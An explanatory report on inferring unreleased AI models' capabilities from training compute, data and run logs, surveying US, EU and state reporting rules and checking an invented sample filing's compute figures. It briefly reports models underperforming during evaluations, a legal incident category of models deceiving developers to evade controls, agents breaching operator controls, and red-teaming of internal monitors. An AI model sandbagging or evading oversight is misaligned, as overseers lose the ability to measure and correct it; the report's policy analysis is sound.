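# Inferring the capabilities of unreleased AI models from reported training compute, data volume and run logs

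## What a training report is and what one might infer from it

A training report is what the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model submits to a public authority about a training run. It states how much computation and data the run used, and the fullest reports include the log that engineers kept during the run. Developers submit these reports because some governments impose duties on training runs above a certain size, as the United States did in 2023 for runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations. The reports matter most for models that nobody outside the company can try. A regulator who cannot test such a model may want to infer from the report what the model can do.

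### How a language model is made

A large language model is a program that continues text. It combines its input with a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next. Its input and output are divided into tokens, which are often only parts of words. Some models use all their parameters for every token, while others use only some of them. The number used for each token is the count of active parameters.

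*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names data, algorithms and computing power (compute) as the three technical inputs to an AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which these inputs are combined. Pre-training is the first stage and usually the largest. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Repeating this over billions or trillions of examples takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

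In post-training, developers make the resulting model usable by training it further on worked examples and rewarding answers that human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that a computer verifies as correct. Training on rewards is called reinforcement learning. Running the finished model also takes operations (inference compute), and a developer can choose to use more of them, for instance by having the model write out long reasoning before it answers. A developer can also add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory or repeated attempts. Both can improve the model's results without changing its parameters.

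An operation, or FLOP, is one elementary arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, as distinct from the number a machine can perform per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs at full speed for a week. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take 50,000 of these chips ten to eleven weeks, and longer in practice because no cluster runs at full speed throughout. Doubling a model's active parameters roughly doubles the operations for each token, so doubling both the parameters and the number of training tokens roughly quadruples the total.

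Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all its probability on "Paris", so its loss there is low. Some loss always remains, because text such as "She opened the door and saw" has many plausible continuations.

These quantities interest a regulator because loss falls in a regular way as they grow. Researchers describe this regularity with scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate loss or test scores to compute, parameters or data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a wide range of models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss fell smoothly as parameters, data and compute increased, as long as none of the three was a bottleneck, and that the shape of the network hardly mattered. They could also roughly predict the loss of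 a long run from the early part of its curve, which is one reason to want the run log. The gains were small. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent, and on their fit a tenfold increase in efficiently used compute cuts it by about 11 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, also notes the small returns. It adds that the slope differs between experimental settings, so a scaling law describes only the range in which it was fitted.

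A model's loss matters because models with lower loss tend to do better at other tasks. This is only a tendency, which accounts for much of the difficulty in reading a filing.

### Kinds of unreleased model

An unreleased model is one that the public cannot use, for any of several reasons.

An unreleased model may still be in training. Its abilities are not yet settled, because its parameters are still changing and most of the post-training lies ahead. The run log is the main record of its progress. A regulator can still learn of the model early. Large runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully, and Heim and Koessler point out that developers can estimate a run's compute before it begins.

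A company may use a finished model only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define this internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before customers did, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). Kwon and Casper say staff often use such models with fewer safeguards than customers would meet, sometimes in a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, and may let them read private code or launch training runs. Outsiders can hardly tell how common these wider permissions are; Stix and colleagues present them as plausible but acknowledge that public evidence is lacking. Engineers can also keep adjusting an in-house model without a fixed release date, so a filing may be out of date when it arrives.

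Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer a broader definition that includes any model doing privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, even if outsiders can use it too. That makes sense for judging the risks of in-house use. Capability is harder to infer for models that meet the narrower definition, because outsiders have no public version to test.

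A developer may instead give a few partners, such as private customers, access to a model. These partners can run their own tests, but a regulator learns the results only if the partners or the developer share them. A partner who wants the model for bookkeeping also has little reason to test whether it can break into a computer network.

Finally, a developer may withhold a finished model because it seems dangerous, costs too much to serve or is worth more as a secret. Stix and colleagues expect secrecy to become a stronger motive, since a company whose model speeds up its own research gains by keeping that model from rivals. Outsiders sometimes learn little more than one striking result about such a model, as with the experimental OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. These kinds of unreleased model overlap, and one model can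 pass through several within a year.

### Why a regulator would turn to indirect evidence

Only the developer can run and test most unreleased models. Once a company releases a model, users complain about it, academics probe it and competitors check the company's claims, whether or not the company cooperates. An in-house model gets none of this scrutiny. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably determine for themselves which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. They describe the problem as circular, because regulators need this information to oversee companies but could only compel companies to provide it through oversight. In the United States, by contrast, nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies submit trial protocols before testing starts.

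Developers sometimes invite outsiders to test their systems. Charnock and colleagues mention that a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the internal monitoring and security systems at Anthropic, another large developer. British and American government testers have also worked on non-public versions of the classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. These testers were looking for holes in safeguards, which is a narrower job than finding out everything a model can do.

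Direct testing can underestimate a model's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experiments in which models performed below their real ability during evaluations. It also cautions that a failed attempt rarely proves a model incapable, because results depend heavily on the examples and the prompt. An estimate from a filing can therefore be useful even if it is less accurate than a perfect test would be.

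Such an estimate naturally starts with compute because it can be measured. Sastry and colleagues list estimating developers' AI capabilities from public information about compute as one way governments could gain visibility into the field. Heim and Koessler note that the company supplying the chips can help confirm how much compute was used without seeing the model's design or data.

### Four conclusions a regulator might draw

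Regulators could want quite different things from the same filing. Ordered by how much evidence each demands, the conclusions are:

1. This run deserves a closer look.
2. This model is probably among the most capable.
3. Its score on a given kind of test lies in a stated range.
4. It has a particular dangerous capability.

A closer look commits the regulator to little, and if the model proves harmless, the review has taken up only the time some people spent answering questions. Heim and Koessler defend using compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a legal duty applies, as an "initial filter" to pick out models for notification, testing and risk assessment. They argue that compute alone should not determine which safeguards a developer must ultimately adopt, because they consider it a very crude proxy for risk.

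Judging whether a model is among the most capable requires a date and some knowledge of competing models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a run that is the largest today would use one twenty-fifth as much compute as the largest runs two years later. Models trained with more compute are also not always more capable. According to the same report, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests.

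A range for a test score, such as "between 60 and 75 per cent on graduate-level science questions", is a bolder and more useful claim because a later test can prove it wrong. The claim has to specify the test conditions, because the same model can score differently depending on whether it can use tools and how much it is allowed to reason.

The size of a training run is much weaker evidence of a specific dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or guiding a novice through the production of a pathogen, than of general ability. Two developers could use equal compute and end up with different models because one of them removed texts about biological threats from the training data. According to research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can prevent a model from acquiring that knowledge. A low compute figure is also poor evidence that a model lacks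 a dangerous capability, because a developer can get considerable ability out of a modest run through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one.

### The chain from compute to capability

To infer a model's abilities from a filing, an analyst must estimate the loss from the reported compute, then the likely test scores from the loss, and then what someone could do with the model on a real task from the scores. Heim and Koessler describe a similar chain from compute through loss and capabilities to risk, and they stress that none of the correlations in it is perfect. Separating test scores from real-world capability is useful because inferring one from the other can go wrong in ways the earlier steps do not. Estimating risk is a further step that depends on attackers, defences and institutions, and a training run provides no information about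 these.

Estimating loss from compute relies on a scaling law, which reflects the methods in use when researchers fitted it. Newer methods need less compute to reach the same performance. According to an estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this algorithmic efficiency has risen by a factor of two to six a year, which compounds to a factor of 4 to 36 over two years. Analysts correct for it by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date, but with a range that wide the correction can itself introduce a large error.

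Inferring test scores from loss raises a different problem, because predicting text and answering questions correctly are different tasks. Heim and Koessler note that on some tasks models got worse with scale, at least for a while, and that on others ability appeared to jump while loss declined gradually. Post-training then raises scores after pre-training. They cite estimates that its benefit can be as large as that of a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, a factor called the compute-equivalent gain. They nevertheless advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually used only about 1 per cent as much. They gave that advice in 2024, before developers invested heavily in training models to reason at length. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent improvements have come increasingly from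 post-training and from compute used when models run, neither of which is included in a pre-training figure.

Test scores often overstate a model's abilities. Some models have been trained on data that contains the test questions, and some produce code that runs but needs much human repair before a real project can use it. Scores may also understate what an unreleased model can do, because staff can give it better tools, fewer restrictions and far more inference compute than a standard test allows. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what share of their in-house inference goes to internal models. Combined with the total amount of inference compute, a large share would hint at abilities beyond what the training compute suggests.

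How much of the chain a regulator needs depends on what it wants to conclude. The reported compute figure may be enough to justify a closer look at a run. To place the model among the most capable, the regulator also needs to estimate effective compute and make some allowance for post-training. To estimate a range of test scores, it needs numerical estimates of both loss and test performance, and any error in the first carries over into the second. Even the whole chain is not enough to infer a dangerous capability without evidence about that specific skill.

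The reasoning doesn't always have to start from compute. If the run log records the loss, the regulator doesn't need to estimate it. Comparing losses between developers takes care, though, because the numbers depend on how each developer divides text into tokens. If the filing also includes test results, the regulator doesn't need to infer them from the loss. How much the regulator still has to estimate depends on what the law requires the developer to disclose.

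## What developers have had to report, from the 10^26 rule to the laws of 2026

To infer a model's capabilities from a developer's filing, an analyst would want the total training compute, the numbers of active parameters and training tokens, the loss recorded during the run, a description of post-training and any test results. None of the main reporting regimes since 2023 lists all of these. Some reveal little more than the existence of a large run, and the newest US federal order does not use compute at all.

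### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 (AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023). Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws.

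That definition depends on what a model can do, which the government does not know about an unreleased model. The order therefore set numerical thresholds to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. A model qualified if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23.

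Section 4.2 does not explain either number. The word "primarily" greatly narrows the lower threshold. A general language model that learned its biology from textbooks and journal articles remained subject to the 10^26 rule, however good at biology it became. A specialised biological model could pass 10^23 operations with fewer than the tens of billions of parameters in the order's definition. The interim conditions applied to "any model" above the thresholds, so compute alone seems to have been enough to require reporting.

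The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This applied to clusters in a single data centre that had fast links between the machines and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, a cluster at this threshold would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. It would contain roughly 320,000 A100 chips. The 50,000 chips that could finish a 10^26 run in ten to eleven weeks are far below the threshold, so cluster reports alone would have missed some developers capable of a reportable run. The reports are more useful for setting an upper limit on how much computation a developer could have done. In 90 days, a cluster at the threshold can perform at most about 7.8 × 10^26 operations.

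Model developers had to describe their current and planned training, state who owned and possessed the model's weights (its trained parameters), and explain how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and harmful behaviour. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. These results would have been more useful than any compute figure to a regulator worried about a particular dangerous capability. But the order required them only for "developed" models, so a company halfway through a training run would have had to report its plans but perhaps no test results.

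All of these duties applied whether a company planned to sell its model or keep it in-house permanently.

Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules making American cloud providers report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Each report would have had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the run, but would not have had to describe the model. The reports would have alerted the government to runs by developers who filed nothing themselves.

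### The Commerce Department's survey and proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That September, it proposed a rule that would have replaced the one-time survey with regular reporting (Federal Register, 2024).

Under the proposal, companies would have emailed BIS in mid-January, April, July and October each year to report any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. A notice due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October. That is early enough to catch most large runs before they start, but a company that decided in late April to begin a run in June could have waited until 15 July to report it. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days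 to answer them, with a further 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop sending notices.

The notice itself could have been nearly empty. It had to identify the run, but the proposal did not require a compute figure, so runs of 1.1 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations could have produced identical emails. Anything of substance would have come in the answers to BIS's questions. The proposed rule lists the topics those questions had to address:

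- training activities and their security;
- ownership and protection of the weights;
- red-team results and the safety measures associated with them;
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

The list does not include token counts, loss curves or parameter counts, but BIS could still have asked for them because the list was a minimum. BIS expected the survey to take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that would be about two months of one person's time each, so BIS evidently planned more than a short form.

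BIS's stated purposes help explain why it chose these topics. Its authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defence. It wanted to know whether American companies could supply the defence industry with reliable models that an adversary could not easily steal or sabotage. BIS also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities, but it expected to learn about them from the developers' own tests, so it had less need for the details an analyst might use to estimate them.

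The proposal counted fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, as training. It was less clear whether developers had to add the stages together, because the duty applied to "any AI model training run" above the threshold. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning might have argued that it had done two runs, each too small to report. BIS also changed the definition of a reportable cluster, dropping the requirement that the machines be in one data centre and raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It left biological models above 10^23 operations to a separate survey.

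BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and acknowledged that the model threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". So in 2024, a notice would have been good evidence that a model would be among the largest in the world. The zero is odd, because BIS had issued its survey more than seven months earlier and presumably had the answers. It may have kept the range wide to avoid revealing them, since the Defense Production Act makes them confidential.

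President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The revocation removed the instruction that the proposed rule was based on. It is not publicly known whether any company ever reported a run above 10^26 operations.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more cumulative compute than this has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Fine-tuning before release counts towards the total. A developer may argue in its notice to the European Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including the number of parameters, dataset size, test results and the number of users.

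The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know before training ends whether they will meet it, because they allocate computing power in advance. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, they should therefore estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run begins. So a European notice could arrive sooner after a developer settles its plans than a quarterly American one would have.

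The notice has to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which in most cases means a compute figure or an estimate of one. The developer keeps a much fuller record, the technical documentation, and must give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. This has to include:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters;
- the training methods and the main design choices;
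- the type and origin of the data and the number of data points;
- the compute used, the training time and the energy consumed.

For models with systemic risk, the developer must add its evaluation results and an account of any adversarial testing.

These fields come closer than those of any other regime to what an analyst needs. Because the filing includes parameters, data and training time, an analyst can check the compute figure against them. But the Act does not list the loss or the run log. A "number of parameters" is naturally read as the total, while compute depends on the active parameters. A "data point" might be a token or a whole document, depending on how the developer counts. An analyst would have to ask about each of these before calculating anything.

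The Act's application to models used only inside a company is disputed. Its duties fall on a "provider", meaning someone who places a model on the EU market, and it excludes research, testing and development before that point. The preamble adds that the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. On a narrow reading, a company does not have to notify anyone about a model it never releases.

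A broader reading relies on the word "essential". If an in-house model writes much of the code for a commercial product, or generates the data on which a commercial model trains, the product arguably depends on it. Supporters can also argue that requiring notification during training would be strange if the Act did not apply until release. This second argument seems weaker to me, but only because a developer usually knows during training whether it intends to sell the model.

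 A regulator therefore cannot count on an EU filing for a model that the company has decided to withhold for good.

The Commission can amend the 10^25 figure as technology changes, but its 2025 guidelines left it in place. As long as the figure stays fixed and the largest runs keep growing, a notice becomes less useful each year for judging how close a model is to the most capable.

### California, New York and Illinois

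California enacted Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, which answers the question the Commerce proposal left open. The developer of the 8 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 stages would therefore exceed the threshold in California. The law also covers a developer that has only started training but intends to pass the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most requirements apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. In October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold.

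Adding up the compute used in each stage of training is harder when different companies carried out the stages. Lawfare, a legal publication, gives the example of a developer that fine-tunes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The statute seems to require the developer to include the compute used to train the original model, but the company that trained it may never have disclosed the figure.

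The main public document under California's law is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law does not require developers to report compute, tokens, parameters or loss. A reader can infer that training took more than 10^26 operations, but not whether it took twice or fifty times that number.

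"Deploy" here means making the model available to a third party, even if only to a few private customers. It does not include giving the model to an outside evaluator for testing or using it in-house. For in-house use, a large developer must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, and are exempt from the state's public records law.

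Under the statute, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The incident must result from a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A thorough summary could therefore discuss the skills that worry regulators, but the law prescribes no particular tests or scores, so a summary could also consist of a few reassuring paragraphs. Low reported risk also does not necessarily mean low capability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen might pose little risk while only trusted staff use it, and its developer might honestly report a low risk from internal use.

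Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report includes whether the incident involved internal use. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Such a report would give outsiders direct evidence of an ability in a model they cannot test. The absence of reports would be much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, since a capable model may never have caused an incident.

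*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks while leaving companies to design their own risk management. That fits the law's emphasis on assessments rather than details of the training run. The definitions may change, since California's Department of Technology must review them by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model falls within them.

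Ziosi adds that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 differed from SB 53 in the models it covered. It applied to models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million in compute, and also to models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. The distillation clause would have covered some capable models whose own training runs were small. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

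### Executive Order 14409 and later federal steps

The federal government returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, agencies are to develop a classified process for measuring how well models carry out advanced cyber tasks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Because the order selects models by testing them, a model from a modest training run could be covered while one trained with 10^27 operations is not.

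The order sets up a voluntary framework and expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. Developers can ask the government to determine whether a model under development meets the designation. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order does not require developers to report any figures about the training run.

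For the models it covers, this access provides better evidence of cyber ability than any filing, because officials can test the model instead of inferring its skills. The evidence is narrow, though, because the designation depends on cyber capability and does not measure, for instance, knowledge of pathogens. The period of access also ends with a planned release to partners. A model with no such release planned would come to officials' attention only if the company chose to approach the government.

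The public learns almost nothing from the process. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source familiar with the discussions says it relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the test material classified but publishing a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether they face review. A compute screen would bring back something like the 10^26 rule as a first filter before direct testing.

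Later federal steps have focused on what happens inside companies. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation (summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). They cover significant actions that an AI agent takes without instruction and in breach of its operator's controls, as well as near-misses. Records of these events could reveal a model's abilities before it is finished, but they would not appear in a run log limited to loss and settings.

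On 3 December, administration officials met companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would have a team of its own and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models. They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. Auditors with enough access might see the training records that regulators lack, but the announced milestones do not include giving the government those records.

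### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | When due | Information | Does it reach a model that is never released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the proposed Commerce rule (order revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological sequence models under the order; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Quarterly, looking six months ahead; answers to questions within 30 days | Training plans, security, ownership of weights, red-team results; no listed field for tokens or loss | Yes |
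| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will | Evidence of meeting the threshold; on request, parameters, data points, compute, training time and evaluation results; no listed field for loss | Disputed |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | At or before deployment; every three months for internal use; incidents within 15 days | Summaries of risk assessments and incident reports; no field for compute, tokens or loss | Partly, through internal-use summaries and incident reports |
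| Executive Order 14409 | NSA decision based on classified cyber tests | Voluntary; access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Access to the model itself; no listed training data | Only if the developer approaches the government |

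## Checking the reported compute figure

A developer calculates its compute figure from other numbers, and a regulator who has those numbers can repeat the calculation in minutes. Deciding which computation to include in the total is harder, and honest developers who make different choices can report figures that differ several-fold.

### The sample filing

The sample filing is an invented report that illustrates the calculations. It describes an unreleased language model in more detail than regulators would get under most of the laws without asking follow-up questions.

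| Item | Value in the sample filing (invented) |
|---|---|
| Active parameters | 4 × 10^11 (400 billion) |
| Training tokens | 5 × 10^13 (50 trillion) |
| Chips | 50,000 Nvidia H100s |
| Length of pre-training | 80 days |
| Utilisation (share of the chips' top speed achieved) | 35 per cent |
| Reported pre-training compute | 1.2 × 10^26 operations |
| Reinforcement learning afterwards | 3 × 10^25 operations |
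| End of training | Late 2026 |

The reported total is therefore 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

### Estimating compute from the model and its data

To process a token, the model multiplies each active parameter by an input number and adds the product to a running sum. This forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. For each parameter, the program computes how the loss would respond to a change in the parameter itself and to a change in its input, which it needs in order to correct earlier layers of the network. Each of these takes another multiplication and addition. Two operations forward and four backward make six, so:

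training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
= 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The formula leaves out some of the computation used to compare each token with others in the same text, and this computation grows with the text's length. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the formula with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. The gap would widen if developers trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

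Only active parameters belong in the formula. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and the rest do no arithmetic on that token. If the sample model has 2 × 10^12 parameters in total, an analyst who used that number would get 6 × 10^26 operations, five times too many. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the total number of parameters, but their formula is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

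The token count can also mislead. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters that was trained on a dataset of only 61 billion tokens, repeated 164 times. The formula uses the total processed in training, which is 10 trillion tokens. A filing that gave only the size of the dataset would make the run look 164 times smaller.

Chips usually perform the multiplication and the addition in one step, called a multiply-accumulate. The 6 in the formula comes from counting that step as two operations. If the developer of the sample model counted each multiply-accumulate as one operation, it would report a total of 7.5 × 10^25 operations, and the model would appear to be below the 10^26 threshold.

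### Estimating compute from the hardware

The other method needs no information about the model:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds
= 50,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.35 × (6.9 × 10^6) ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The peak speed is the H100's theoretical maximum for 16-bit numbers. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. If the sample run had used 8-bit numbers at the same 35 per cent utilisation, the hardware estimate would be 2.4 × 10^26, so the analyst has to know the number format.

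Chips run below their peak speed because they sit idle while data arrives and other calculations finish. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation at 20 to 60 per cent. Hardware failures are common but can have little effect on utilisation. A cluster of 100,000 chips has one about every half hour. Meta had one every three hours when it trained Llama 3, and the interruptions lowered utilisation by only about 1 per cent.

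The two estimates for the sample filing agree almost exactly, but they may not be independent. Engineers often calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens processed per second by six times the active parameters, then dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. If the developer did this, the hardware estimate relies on the same parameter count as the architecture estimate, so the two will agree even if that count is wrong.

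A regulator who distrusts the utilisation figure can still use the number of chips and the dates of the run to set limits on its compute. At full speed, 50,000 H100s would perform 3.4 × 10^26 operations in 80 days, so the run cannot have been larger than that. At 20 to 60 per cent utilisation, the total is between 6.8 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^26. The run exceeded 10^26 operations if utilisation was above about 29 per cent. To narrow the range, the regulator could ask for measurements from the chips or compare the filing with a cloud provider's records. Developers may be more willing to share this information than details of the model's design, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation.

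Readers cannot check the reinforcement learning figure in the sample filing, because the filing gives neither tokens nor chip-hours for that stage. Utilisation is also much lower than in pre-training, since the model spends much of the time generating answers. How much lower is uncertain. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 5 to 20 per cent in their main text but 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. At 10 per cent, 3 × 10^25 operations would occupy all 50,000 chips for about 70 days, nearly as long as pre-training, which used four times as many operations.

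### When the estimates disagree

If the hardware estimate is higher, the chips probably did work that the parameter and token counts leave out. They may have generated synthetic data or run experiments between stretches of training. Developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. Repeating the entire forward pass this way would raise the count from six operations per parameter to eight, although the Commission lets developers leave out the extra operations. A large gap could also mean that the developer understated the number of tokens or omitted a stage of training. If the sample filing had claimed 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, with everything else unchanged, the architecture estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10^25, less than a third of the hardware estimate. The regulator should then ask the developer how it used the chips for the rest of the 80 days.

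If the architecture estimate is higher, the listed chips could not have trained the described model in the stated time. The developer may have given total instead of active parameters, or the analyst may have used the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run. The developer may also have kept some parameters fixed, and these require about four operations per token instead of six. If none of these explains the gap, the filing most likely omits some chips or some days.

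Small gaps between the two estimates are normal. Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 estimates for models with published details and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. In earlier work they cite, the gap was at most a factor of two, but given the spread in the newer results, a few honest filings could probably exceed that. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about 1.4 × 10^26 for estimates of 1.2 × 10^26 and 1.7 × 10^26.

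The European Commission lets developers choose their method, provided that they document their assumptions and that, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The sample filing's total could therefore be anywhere from 1.05 × 10^26 to 1.95 × 10^26, all of which is above 10^26. Pre-training alone could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26, which falls on both sides of an American threshold of 10^26. An error of this size hardly matters for inferring capability, because it would change the expected loss by 1 or 2 per cent on the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted.

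Developers might one day use cryptography to prove that a run happened as reported without revealing the data or parameters, but such proofs still take far too much computation for a run this large.

### What belongs in the total

Both estimates can be accurate but cover the wrong computation. The Commission says developers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The two approaches treat several common practices differently.

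| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Counts if the data are not public, including discarded samples | Counts only if the data depend on the model in training |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | Need not count | Does not count if the teacher stays fixed |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | Need not count | Does not count if the reward model stays fixed |
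| Experiments that yield only lessons | Need not count | Do not count |
| Existing models combined into a new one | All their training counts | Depends on how the developer combines them |
| Minor techniques | No separate exemption | Developers may omit details if these total less than 20 per cent |

The rule on synthetic data can change the total a lot. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. If the model generates its own samples and they are equally long, generation takes 100 × 2 operations per parameter for each token of sample length, and training takes 10 × 6. A developer that counted only the training would miss about three-quarters of the operations. Much reinforcement learning follows this pattern, so the regulator should ask whether the 3 × 10^25 operations in the sample filing include the failed attempts. In pre-training, according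 to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing used in AI, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent of the model's pre-training compute budget, an unusually large share.

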